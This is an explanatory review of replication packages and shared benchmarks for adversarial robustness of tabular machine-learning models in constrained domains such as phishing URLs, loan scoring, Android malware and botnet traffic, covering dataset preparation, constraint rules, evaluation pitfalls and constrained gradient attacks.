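# Replication packages and shared benchmarks for adversarial robustness in constrained domains

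## What constrained domains are and what a replication package contains

Banks use machine-learning models to score loan applications, and security companies use them to flag phishing pages, botnet traffic and malware. These models typically take a table of numbers, with one row per application, web address or program, and assign each row to a class such as "phishing" or "legitimate". A fraudster has reason to alter an input until the model gets it wrong. How well a model withstands such changes is called its adversarial robustness. Many of the methods for studying it come from image recognition, where an image is still valid after a few pixels are changed.

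In a constrained domain, inputs must obey rules of arithmetic, format or function, and most arbitrary changes produce inputs that cannot exist. For example, a program with a few bytes changed at random may not run, and a loan record contains an error if the monthly instalment does not follow from the amount and interest rate. Research groups who want to compare defences in such a domain must agree on the rules, on an attack that obeys them and on how to count an input that breaks one. This is a major reason researchers release replication packages, which contain the data, code, models, settings and instructions that others need to rerun a study and build on it.

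### Adversarial examples and impossible URLs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the usual definition. For a classifier f and an input x whose true class is y, the altered input x′ must satisfy

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y$$

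The left-hand condition keeps the altered input close to the original, and the right-hand one requires a wrong answer. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. The subscript p specifies how to measure that change. L0 counts the altered features, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

A phishing dataset illustrates the trouble with applying this to tables. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (Hannousse and Yahiouche, 2020) describes a dataset of 11,430 URLs, half of them phishing. Each URL has 87 features, including its total length, the length of its hostname (the part that names the site) and the number of dots, hyphens and slashes. Suppose a phishing URL has 24 characters, seven for "http://" and 17 for the hostname. An attack designed for images changes the numbers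 in whatever direction makes the model less sure, and it may end at a URL length of 20 and a hostname length of 21. Two features have changed by four each, so the L0 distance is 2, the L∞ distance is 4 and the L2 distance is about 5.7. The change is small by these measures, but no URL can be shorter than its own hostname, so no real URL could produce the new row.

Setting the slash count to zero would break a different rule, since the URL's opening already contains two slashes. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) includes this dataset in its benchmark and lists 14 such rules for the URLs. Seven are linear, like the rule on lengths, and the other seven have the form "if this count is above zero, so is that one".

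Researchers distinguish the feature space, which is the table of numbers the model works on, from the problem space, which is the set of real objects, such as URLs, apps, network traffic and loan applications. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature mapping as the function that turns an object into its row in the table. For software and many other objects, this function has no inverse, because several objects can share one row and many rows match no object. An attacker who has found a promising row must therefore still find an object that produces it. Editing a real object also rarely changes only one number. Adding a hyphen to a hostname, for example, raises the hostname length, the URL length and the hyphen count. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features. They ask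 designers of problem-space attacks to state which edits the attacker can make, what the object must still do afterwards, whether it would look plausible to a human inspector, and which ordinary filters it must survive.

In their review, Dyrmishi and colleagues set out a few types of feature-space rules. Some features, such as a date of birth, cannot change. Others must keep to a range or format, so an age is a whole number and a category is one of those on the list. The hardest rules to respect tie features together. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, and in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024), body mass index must follow from height and weight. Attackers are also limited by which data they can reach. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *FraudBench* that a loan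 applicant can misreport an income but cannot edit the credit bureau's records. They add that a bank can reject a record that breaks the rules before it reaches any model, so such a record is invalid data and poses no threat.

A perturbation budget does not replace these rules. Itzhakev and colleagues argue that L2 and L∞ distances are meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a scale. Even L0 can mislead, because switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" changes only one feature but alters the applicant's risk. Still, 34 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed used an Lp distance as an attack objective.

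### Access, defences and scores

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which input changes will degrade its performance most. Black-box access only lets the attacker submit inputs and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Grey-box access lies between the two.

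The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly. For neural networks, this takes an average of eight to ten times the computation of ordinary training, according to a figure cited in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022).

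Two scores recur throughout the literature. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that it then misclassifies. The two do not always sum to 100%, because studies sometimes calculate them over different inputs. Suppose a model recognises 90 of 100 phishing URLs and an attack makes it miss 30 of those 90. Robust accuracy over all 100 URLs is 60%, while attack success rate over the 90 it originally recognised is 33%. If the study calculates both scores over those 90, they are 67% and 33%, which sum to 100%.

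Impossible inputs distort both scores. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) report that evaluations often score models on altered rows without checking that each row is valid, which can make a model look weaker than it is. Zeng and colleagues object that discarding the invalid rows afterwards cannot show how an attack would have done if it had followed the rules from the start, so a model may look stronger than it is. Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, gives less weight to altered rows that are invalid or far from the original. But its three validity tests only check how the table encodes categories, so they would pass a row whose hostname is longer than its URL.

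### The parts of a package

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose materials have been checked. Its policy, *Artifact Review and Badging*, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for a study or that the experiment generated. A replication package is a collection of these artifacts. For a robustness study in a constrained domain, it would ideally contain the following.

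| Part | In the phishing case | What a later researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The URLs and saved copies of the pages | Check the labels, compute new features, attack real objects |
| Processed data | The feature table, and which rows served for training and testing | Train on the same rows; look for overlap between training and test |
| Constraints | The 14 rules in a form that a program can check | Reject impossible rows; correct a wrong or missing rule |
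| Attack code | The program that alters phishing rows | Attack a new model in the same way |
| Defended models | The trained parameters | Try a new attack without repeating the training |
| Settings and seeds | The budget, the number of attack steps, the numbers that start the random generator | Separate a real difference from a changed setting or from luck |
| Scripts | Code that runs the experiment and computes the scores | See exactly which inputs a score counts |
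| Checks on the output | The results that a correct run should give | Know whether the rerun worked |

For example, the package that Dyrmishi and colleagues released with their 2022 study contains seven attacks, seven datasets, trained models and the code for the experimental protocol.

Raw data is easy to leave out because the published experiment runs without it. Hannousse and Yahiouche complained that most phishing datasets before theirs contained feature values but no URLs. Phishing pages soon go offline, so nobody could later compute a new feature or check a doubtful label. Their own dataset uses the URLs as the index of its table and stores the structure of each page in a separate file.

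Settings are missing even more often, at least in one neighbouring literature. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) is a systematic review of defences built on generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of models trained against each other to produce synthetic data. Of its 231 experiments, 16 had reported repeated runs, 17 had public material from their authors, and two had stated random seeds. Without seeds or repeated runs, a reader cannot tell whether a defence that scores two points higher than another would do so again.

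A replication package also includes instructions. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), a study of 100 packages from a leading software engineering conference, recommends documentation that describes the project and its system requirements and explains how to install it, run it and validate the result. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) notes that a code-hosting site is convenient for users but recommends that authors also deposit a copy in an archive that issues a permanent identifier.

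### Reproducing, replicating and comparing

Researchers reproduce a result when they obtain it again with the authors' own materials, for example by running the released script on the released URLs and getting the same robust accuracy. They replicate it when they obtain it with independently made materials, for example by collecting new URLs and writing their own attack. The difference matters most when the package contains a mistake. If the authors coded the hostname rule backwards, everyone who runs their code will get exactly the same wrong number, and only a group working independently is likely to get a different one.

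The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* calls rerunning author-supplied material a weak form of check but defends it as a first step. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped ACM's definitions of "replication" and "reproduction" to match usage in other sciences, so a "Results Replicated" badge from before mid-May 2020 certifies what ACM now calls reproduction.

A package made for one paper is meant to let others verify and extend that paper's claims. A shared benchmark fixes the data, the attacks and the scoring rules so that many groups can enter their own defences and compare the results. A package can become a shared benchmark as more people use it. Hannousse and Yahiouche released their dataset of URLs with a single study of phishing classifiers, though they hoped for wider use. In November 2026, *PHISHREV+*, a paper on a new phishing detector, described the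 dataset as a widely adopted standard benchmark.

### The case for sharing, and the worry about it

Advocates of sharing mainly argue that it makes results comparable. Hannousse and Yahiouche argued that when each group tests on its own data, the findings depend on the dataset and nobody can rank the systems. Simonetto and colleagues suspect that work on tabular attacks lags behind work on images partly because it lacks standard benchmarks. Image researchers have had a public leaderboard, RobustBench, since 2020, but their long head start may also explain the gap.

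The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues gives the comparability argument some numbers. Its 53 papers describe 61 attacks and draw on 61 datasets, more than half of which appear in only one study. Just five datasets appear in more than four studies, and the phishing URLs are one of them. Practical realism is uneven:

| What the study took into account | Studies, of 53 |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack fools the model | 53 |
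| Feasibility (at least some domain rules) | 44 |
| Rules that tie features together | 28 |
| All three types of rule | 13 |
| Any defence | 19 |
| Plausibility to a human inspector | 11 |
| Whether the altered input keeps its original meaning | 6 |

So most authors know that rules matter, but about a quarter handle every type. Some of the low counts reflect disagreement more than neglect. A few of the reviewed authors argue that attacks on tabular data shouldn't have to be plausible or preserve meaning, because any feasible attack that achieves the attacker's goal is a threat, whatever it looks like.

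Public code exists for 21 of the 61 attacks. (A sentence in the review's discussion gives 21 as the number of attacks without code, but the attack-by-attack tables support the lower figure for attacks with code.) Nine of the 19 attacks that follow the model's gradients have public code, compared with two of the 14 that train a separate model to generate adversarial examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the second group contains many near-identical designs whose authors seldom compared them with one another. The one paper that did compare several designs is among the two with code. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it is what one would expect if missing code makes comparison too laborious.

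Sharing also makes it easier for newcomers to start. In the 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an attack that modifies real malware files took 45.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for a generic attack on the feature table. Generating 10,000 realistic examples would therefore take more than five days of computing, and adversarially training a model on them would take more time. A newcomer who can download the examples and the defended models can skip both steps.

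The remaining argument for public data is that outsiders can find errors in it. Simonetto and colleagues found that many prepared versions of data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, had leakage, meaning that information about the answer had slipped into the training data and made prediction trivial. They prepared their own version from the raw records. Public data made the discovery possible, but it had also let other people build on the flawed versions.

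Everyone who uses a shared benchmark inherits its mistakes, and agreement between their results can then look like confirmation. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) argue in *PhreshPhish* that existing phishing datasets have this problem. Some entries labelled as phishing are takedown notices, because the host had removed the page before the collector reached it. Random splitting can also put pages built from the same criminal toolkit into both the training and the test set, so a model scores well by recognising near-copies.

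They also object to unrealistic base rates, and the two camps disagree about how much of a dataset should be phishing. Hannousse and Yahiouche recommended equal numbers of phishing and legitimate URLs, because classifiers had done worse on unbalanced data in earlier experiments. Dalton and colleagues built test sets with between 0.05% and 5% phishing, to better match what a deployed detector encounters. The choice affects how accurate a detector's warnings appear. If a detector catches 95% of phishing pages and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, 95% of its warnings are correct on a balanced set, but fewer than 1% are correct when phishing makes up 0.05% of the pages.

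Another shared defect is age. Hannousse and Yahiouche wanted datasets to carry dates so that researchers could retest their systems on newer collections as phishing tactics changed. The detector in *PHISHREV+* still used the 2020 collection six years later, so its scores measure performance against phishing from 2020 or earlier.

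## Preparing the data and writing down the constraints

Before a model can be attacked or defended, someone has to choose the data, define the labels, select the features, split the rows into training and test sets, and write down the constraints that an altered row must satisfy. TabularBench, the 2024 benchmark that includes the phishing URLs, is a useful example because it describes how five datasets were prepared and supplies constraints for each.

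### Choosing the source

Simonetto and colleagues set four criteria for datasets. A dataset had to be public, with clear definitions of its features and preprocessing. It had to come from a real application and contain no simulated data. It had to support a meaningful binary classification task. Its features had to be linked by constraints that were either stated or easy to infer from the feature definitions. After what they call an extensive review, only five datasets qualified. The main text of their paper describes them as follows.

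| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Constraints | Class balance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
| LCLD | Score loan applications | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 80 / 20 |
| Malware | Detect malicious Windows programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 45.5 / 54.5 |
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50 / 50 |
| WiDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 91.4 / 8.6 |

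The number of rows in a dataset is a poor guide to how much evidence a robustness test will produce. TabularBench attacks only the critical class, the one an attacker wants to escape, and in CTU that class makes up less than 1% of the data. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group, also used CTU. Its test set of about 55,000 rows yielded 389 botnet examples to attack, so each example moved the score by about a quarter of a percentage point. The URL dataset has one-seventeenth as many rows as CTU but supplied 1,129 examples.

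The criteria also limit what the benchmark can cover. Simonetto and colleagues restricted it to two-class problems because they found no public dataset with both domain constraints and more than two classes. A benchmark of malware families, for example, would require preparing new data first.

### Labels, features and splits in the loan data

LCLD, one row of that table, took a lot of preparation. The raw data comes from Lending Club and describes approved loans, with 151 features for each. Simonetto and colleagues kept only loans that the borrower had fully repaid or the lender had written off as a loss ("charged off"). Charged-off loans get the label 1.

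The paper calls the critical class "rejected loans", but the data contain no rejected applications. A robustness score on LCLD therefore measures how easily an approved borrower who later defaulted could have passed for one who repaid. Applicants whom Lending Club rejected may differ from these borrowers, and a bank would need its model to resist manipulation by those applicants too.

Dropping unfinished loans also makes the newest loans in the table unrepresentative, even though every label is correct. A three-year loan issued shortly before the data ends can have a final status only if the borrower repaid or defaulted early.

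Simonetto and colleagues next removed features that were missing in more than 30% of the training rows and features that nobody could have known when the borrower applied. They then applied one-hot encoding, which replaces a category such as the loan's purpose with a yes/no column for each possible purpose. The result was 47 input columns, according to the paper's appendix.

Removing information recorded after the application prevents leakage, a defect that this group found in many ready-made versions of the Lending Club data. For example, if a table still has a column for money recovered after default, only defaulted loans have an entry there, so a model can identify defaults from that column alone. Leakage also distorts robustness scores, because the model will look almost impossible to fool if the attack cannot change the leaked column and will be trivial to fool if it can. Neither result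 would apply to a lender who has to decide before the loan begins.

Leakage can also come from combinations of columns that look harmless individually. The Czech Technical University hosts a different public loan dataset, with 682 loans and four status codes, two for finished loans and two for unfinished ones. Its page warns that a loan is unfinished exactly when its start date plus its duration falls on or after 1 January 1999. A model trained to predict all four codes could therefore separate finished from unfinished loans without learning anything about the borrower.

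The last step, described in the appendix, was to split the rows at random into about 915,000 loans for training and 305,000 for testing, with the same share of charged-off loans in each set. This split lets the model train on loans issued after some of those in its test set. A lender can only learn from past loans, so testing on loans issued after the training loans would be closer to real use.

TabularBench may offer both random and date-based splits. A code example in the paper loads a dataset named "lcld_v2_iid", and "iid" commonly refers to randomly drawn data. TabularBench's *Datasets* documentation page instead lists "lcld_time", which suggests a split by date. Anyone comparing a new defence with published scores should check which of the two datasets produced them.

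### What an attacker can change

Once the table is complete, the authors have to specify which changes count as possible. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) groups the rules into four types: immutable features, boundaries, data types and relationships between features.

Deciding which features are immutable takes some judgement about the attacker. In the loan data, the group froze 19 features that Lending Club controls. In CTU, 324 of the 756 features are immutable. In Malware, only 88 of 24,222 are immutable, chosen using Microsoft's description of the file format. Some decisions are debatable. For example, the phishing table includes a site's page rank and whether Google has indexed it, which an attacker can influence only slowly and indirectly.

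A feature that the attacker cannot set directly may still change. A borrower does not choose the monthly instalment directly, for example, but it falls when the borrower asks for a smaller loan. Freezing the instalment would rule out this ordinary change, and leaving it unconstrained would let an attack choose a figure that contradicts the rest of the application. A package should therefore let the instalment change, but only in line with the loan's other terms.

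### The forms that constraints take

These examples from the 2021 paper and the library's documentation show how varied the rules are.

| Form | Dataset | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | URL | The hostname is at most as long as the URL |
| Linear | Malware | The number of listed system functions that a program imports is below its total number of imports |
| Fixed limit | CTU | A packet has at most 1,500 bytes |
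| Comparison with the original | CTU | The number of connections does not fall |
| Choice from a list | LCLD | The loan runs for 36 or 60 months |
| Non-linear | LCLD | The instalment follows from the amount, interest rate and term |
| If a then b | URL | If "http" appears, at least one slash appears |

A linear rule only adds features, subtracts them or multiplies them by fixed numbers. The instalment rule is harder to satisfy because the features multiply each other and one is an exponent. In the 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues give it as

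$$I = \frac{L \, R \, (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

Here, I is the monthly instalment, L the amount of the loan, R the monthly interest rate and T the term in months. The monthly instalment on a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month is $332.14 over 36 months and $222.44 over 60. An attack that switches the term from 36 to 60 must therefore lower the instalment by about $110, or the instalment will be impossible for a loan with that amount, rate and term.

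The group wrote these rules in a small formal language. An expression can contain constants, features, the original value of a feature, and the four basic arithmetic operations. A rule compares two expressions or requires a value to come from a list, and "and" and "or" join rules. The CTU rule that connections do not fall needs the original value, because it requires the new value to be at least as large as the original.

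A conditional rule needs no extra operator because, when a and b are counts, "if a is above zero, then b is above zero" means the same as "a is zero, or b is above zero". The instalment formula is harder to write because it raises a number to a power, which is not among the four operations. Since the term can only be 36 or 60 months, an author could write the formula as two cases, each using repeated multiplication. TabularBench also lets users define new operators.

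Lenders round instalments to the cent, so requiring equality constraints to hold exactly would reject genuine loans. The library therefore allows a tolerance. A replication package should record this setting, because a tolerance that is too tight rejects real rows and one that is too loose lets an attack violate the constraint by more than rounding explains.

The library can also test a whole dataset against its rules, and its documentation states that every row in the supplied datasets passes. Any package should include this easy check, because when a genuine row fails a rule, the rule is usually wrong. The check cannot detect missing rules, though, because leaving out a rule never causes a row to fail.

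### Written rules and inferred rules

Someone has to think of every rule in such a list, which takes knowledge of lending, network protocols or file formats. An alternative is to infer the relationships between features from the data. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) describe several earlier attacks that do this. Tian and colleagues record the correlations between features in a matrix and use it to set the direction and size of each change. Erdemir and colleagues combine correlations with measures of each feature's influence on the model. Simonetto and colleagues object that such methods restrict the altered rows without making them fully feasible.

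Correlation is a weak substitute for a rule like the instalment formula. Because large loans tend to have large instalments, an attack based on correlation would raise both together, but the new instalment would almost certainly not match the formula.

In December 2024, Itzhakev and colleagues published a framework that uses regression models, which predict a number from other features, to keep related features consistent when an attack changes one of them. For example, an attack that lowers a patient's weight must also update their body mass index. Regression can capture relationships too complicated for anyone to write down as a formula, such as how an employee's performance rating depends on completed projects, client satisfaction and feedback from colleagues.

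A stated limit of the method is that the dependencies must not be circular. Body mass index is straightforward, but loans are harder because a lender can calculate the instalment from the amount, rate and term, or the amount from the other three. Someone must still decide which features determine the others before the regression can begin.

Fitted relationships also describe what is typical rather than what is possible. Income and credit score may rise together across most applicants, but an applicant can inflate a stated income without affecting the score. A regression that adjusts the score to match would produce a more typical row and miss the real attack. Itzhakev and colleagues want altered rows to look coherent enough to escape a defender's anomaly detector, and typical values help with that. But a benchmark meant to cover what an attacker could submit needs a standard based on what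 is possible.

A missing rule makes the model look weaker than it is, because impossible rows count as successful attacks, while a false rule makes it look stronger by forbidding changes that an attacker could really make. Written lists are more likely to miss rules and inferred lists to include false ones, though either can have both problems. In security, a false rule is probably more dangerous, because it can lead people to trust a model that is easy to fool.

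The division is less clear in practice, because the "written" constraints for LCLD include 94 boundary conditions taken from the lowest and highest values in the training data. These limits depend on who happened to borrow. If the richest borrower in the data earned $2 million, the benchmark would treat an income of $2.1 million as impossible.

The Malware rules combine the two approaches more usefully. Simonetto and colleagues examined the format description, original program files, and versions altered by AIMED, an attack that changes malware while preserving its harmful effect. Checking a proposed rule against altered files that still work can show that the rule is too strict. Ordinary files are a weaker check because nobody has tried to push them to the limits of the format.

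### When the documentation disagrees with itself

Another advantage of written constraints is that outsiders can read and count them. Doing this for TabularBench reveals several conflicts between the paper's main text and other descriptions by the same group.

| Item | Main text of the benchmark paper | Other descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| LCLD features | 28 | 47, in the appendix and the 2021 paper |
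| LCLD constraints | 9, all non-linear | 10, of which 3 linear and 7 non-linear |
| CTU constraints | 360, all linear | 326 linear and 34 non-linear, in the 2021 paper |
| URL constraints | 14, all linear | 7 linear and 7 of the "if a then b" form |
| WiDS constraints | 31 | 30, in the appendix |
| Malware class balance | 45.5 / 54.5 | 50 / 50, in the library's documentation |

The last of these is probably a slip in the benchmark paper. The 2021 paper describes a malware dataset of the same size, 17,584 programs, split equally into 8,792 malicious and 8,792 harmless ones. The appendix also labels the phishing data "ISCX-URL2016", which is the name of a different collection of URLs, although the description and citation match Hannousse and Yahiouche's dataset.

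The conflict over LCLD is harder to resolve. The released library's documentation repeats it, listing 28 features in a table but 47 features and 10 constraints in the text below. Both feature counts could be correct if 28 is the number before one-hot encoding and 47 the number after, but that would not explain the missing constraint. Or the group may have revised the dataset, as the "v2" in its name suggests, and kept the older description, which matches the 2021 text almost word for word. Users can check which figures the code uses by loading the dataset and counting its columns and constraints.

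The number of columns matters because it affects which changes fit within the perturbation budget. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and calculated the largest possible L2 distance for LCLD as 6.86, the square root of 47, so they were measuring distance across the one-hot columns. Switching a loan's purpose turns one column off and another on, a distance of about 1.41. Their budget was 0.2, so on these figures no attack could have changed a category. If a single column held the purpose as a number between 0 and 1, some switches might fit within the budget. Two groups could therefore report the same budget for the same loans while allowing different attacks.

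### Malware labels, dates and sources

Malware data is also hard to prepare because nobody knows for certain which programs are malicious. Researchers often submit an app to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, and label it malware if the number of engines that flag it reaches a threshold they have chosen.

In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) examined this choice and four others in Android malware data. They first compared two respected datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both follow the guidelines of TESSERACT, an earlier framework that calls for training on older apps, testing on newer ones and keeping the share of malware realistic, at about 10%. When they restricted both datasets to 2014–2018 and tested five malware detectors on each, every detector scored consistently higher on APIGraph. Following the TESSERACT guidelines was evidently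 not enough to make the results comparable.

One difference was the antivirus threshold, which was 15 engines for APIGraph and 4 for Transcendent. The threshold affects which apps stay in the dataset as well as how they are labelled, because researchers usually discard apps that some engines flag but too few to meet the threshold. In AndroZoo, a collection of more than 25 million Android apps, a threshold of 4 removes over 56% of the apps that at least one engine flagged, and the malware that remains may be easier to recognise.

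To measure the effect, Chow and colleagues imitated how each dataset was built and changed only the threshold. They scored detectors with F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of warnings that are correct, and summarised it over the whole test period as a number between 0 and 1. A detector called HCC scored 0.84 on the original APIGraph, 0.83 with a threshold of 4, and 0.77 with a threshold of 2. The drop was larger over the last 18 months of the data, from 0.84 to 0.68. On Transcendent, changing the threshold to 2 or 15 made no statistically significant difference to the yearly average.

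Chow and colleagues recommend a threshold of 2 to keep the sample closer to the full population of malware. The evidence is mixed, since the effect appeared clearly in only one of the two datasets. Lower scores at this threshold could also come partly from harmless apps that two engines flagged by mistake. The researchers cite earlier work in which 2 was the lowest threshold with stable labels, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

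The app's source had a much stronger effect. In APIGraph, nearly all the harmless apps are from Google Play, while 82% of the malware is from VirusShare, a malware repository. A detector can score well on such data by recognising where an app came from. Chow and colleagues tested this with 60,000 apps, split equally between harmless and malicious apps, and between Google Play and other markets. For each experiment they trained on 20,000 apps and tested on 5,000. The table gives F1 for HCC and for DREBIN, an older and simpler detector.

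| Training data | Test data | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play only | Google Play only | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Google Play only | Other markets only | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Harmless apps and malware from different market groups | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Harmless apps and malware from different market groups | Market groups swapped | 0.082 | 0.076 |

In the last two rows, the harmless apps and malware came from different markets. Both detectors achieved their best scores in the table with this setup, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers swapped the markets, as one would expect if the detectors had learned to identify the market. Chow and colleagues recommend taking harmless apps and malware from the same markets and reporting results for each market separately.

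They did not test adversarial attacks, and they leave the effect of these biases on robustness to later work. The biases could still make a robustness benchmark misleading. If a model relies on traces of the market, an attacker may only need to imitate those traces, and a defence that removes this weakness may do nothing against better-disguised malware.

### Splits that ignore time, and splits that are lucky

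Researchers who want to keep their data in chronological order first have to decide how to date each app. Android apps carry a date in their executable code, but attackers can easily change it, and development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Old malware also reappears. Chow and colleagues imitated Transcendent's sampling twice, using AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and in May 2025. The two samples covered the same period and followed the same rules, but their mix of malware families differed.

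The date VirusTotal first received an app is a poor guide to when users could download it. Chow and colleagues compared several kinds of date for 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023. For malware from 2023, the VirusTotal dates matched the Google Play upload dates no better than randomly assigned later dates did. The researchers recommend using a market's own upload dates when a dataset is meant to represent that market.

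Even a correct chronological split can favour one detector by chance. The researchers trained each detector on one year of Transcendent and tested it on the next, for four pairs of years. MalScan, a detector that analyses the links between parts of an app's code, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. It beat both DREBIN and HCC in the final pair but lost to both in the other three. A paper that reported only the final pair could have truthfully presented MalScan as the best of the three.

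Chow and colleagues propose averaging over successive splits and reporting the standard deviation alongside the mean. On Transcendent, this gives a mean of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06 for DREBIN, and a mean of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.16 for MalScan. The procedure would be just as informative in robustness studies, but it requires training more models, and adversarial training would multiply the computation needed for each one several times. This may discourage its use there.

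The researchers still had to choose the size of the dataset. For apps from 2021–2023, an existing statistical method for choosing a sample size gave 26,947 apps, of which only 206 were malware. HCC's average score on such samples was 0.03. When the researchers sampled each class separately, malware made up 42% of the data and the score rose to 0.60. They then added enough harmless apps to bring malware down to 10%, which required 196,450 apps and gave a score of 0.46. A detector's apparent quality can therefore depend heavily on the composition of the sample. Chow and colleagues released the code for this last method, together with identifiers for a dataset built with it.

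They also surveyed 527 papers on Android malware detection and found 42 datasets. Of these, 33 were built without regard to the type of date, and only seven came with tests on different chronological splits. More than half mixed apps from several sources. No authors explained their choice of dataset size. By this count, 40 of the 42 datasets violated at least three of the five recommendations. But the survey judges older work by rules that its authors had just proposed, and the two datasets that did best come from earlier projects by some of the same people, so the individual counts are more informative than the overall verdict.

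### Errors in intrusion-detection data

Datasets of network attacks have had problems for longer. Real traffic is hard to release because of privacy, so researchers have often generated artificial traffic instead. Chow and colleagues note that two early collections of this kind, DARPA from 1998–99 and KDD99, contained artefacts of the generation process. They also cite a recent study by Flood and colleagues that identified six poor practices in intrusion-detection datasets, including wrong labels, unclear evidence for which traffic was malicious, too little variety and features that depend heavily on one another.

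TabularBench's botnet data may also lack variety, even though the traffic comes from a real university campus. The library loads the dataset as "ctu_13_neris", and Neris is a single botnet family. If all the botnet examples belong to that family, a defence that does well on them may have learned to resist only that botnet's behaviour. Constraint checks cannot detect this problem or wrong labels, because a mislabelled row can still describe possible traffic.

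## Choosing attack code that respects the constraints

A benchmark can list every rule of a domain and still give misleading scores if its attack code handles the rules badly. When an attack ends on a row that breaks a rule, TabularBench counts the attack as a failure and the model's answer as correct. Anything that stops an attack from finding valid rows therefore makes the model look robust.

Few attacks can handle a full set of constraints. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues compared attacks on tabular data and credited only their own with supporting constraints that relate features to each other. Their list omits FENCE, a gradient attack on botnet detectors that Dyrmishi and colleagues had placed among the attacks that handle the most types of constraint. Simonetto and colleagues' four attacks, CPGD, CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA, build on one another, and TabularBench uses CAA.

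### Why ordinary gradient attacks fail

Most attacks on neural networks use the model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows how much a small increase in each feature would raise or lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack from image research, moves the row a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. If the row has left the perturbation budget, PGD moves it back to the edge, and then it repeats both operations:

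$$x^{(k+1)} = P\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \, \nabla l(h(x^{(k)}), y)\right)$$

Here h is the model, l the loss, y the true class and η the step size. P is the projection back into the budget. No term in the formula represents the rules of the domain.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD and three alternatives against two neural networks, one for the Lending Club loans (LCLD) and one for the botnet traffic (CTU). The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs for which each attack found a valid row within the budget, a row that fooled the model, and a row that met both conditions.

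| Attack | Loans: valid | Loans: fools model | Loans: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fools model | Botnet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then a solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CPGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

PGD fooled the botnet detector every time, but none of the traffic it produced was possible. The group tried to correct this by passing PGD's output to Gurobi, a mathematical solver, to find a nearby row that satisfied all the rules. Gurobi always found one for the botnet data, but the detector classified every corrected row as botnet traffic. For the loan data, Gurobi rarely found a valid row. The group therefore designed attacks that try to fool the model and satisfy the rules at the same time.

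### Turning a rule into a penalty

An attack can only work towards satisfying a rule if it can measure how badly a row breaks that rule. Simonetto and colleagues therefore translate each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is a tiny number |
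| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| Both of two rules | the sum of their penalties |
| Either of two rules | the smaller of their penalties |

For example, the loan rules require a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than total accounts. If an attack produces a 50-month loan for a borrower with 12 open accounts but only 10 total accounts, it breaks both rules. The nearest permitted term is 60 months, so the term's penalty is 10. The two excess open accounts add 2, for a total penalty of 12.

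The gradient of the penalty also pushes a term of 50 months towards 60, because 60 is closer than 36, even if the model would be easier to fool with a 36-month loan. A gradient attack can get stuck this way when a rule allows more than one value.

Constrained PGD (CPGD) subtracts all the penalties from the loss that the attack tries to raise:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = l(h(x), y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i)$$

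Each ω is one rule. The rest of the procedure is like PGD, except that the code also repairs violations of some rules directly after each step.

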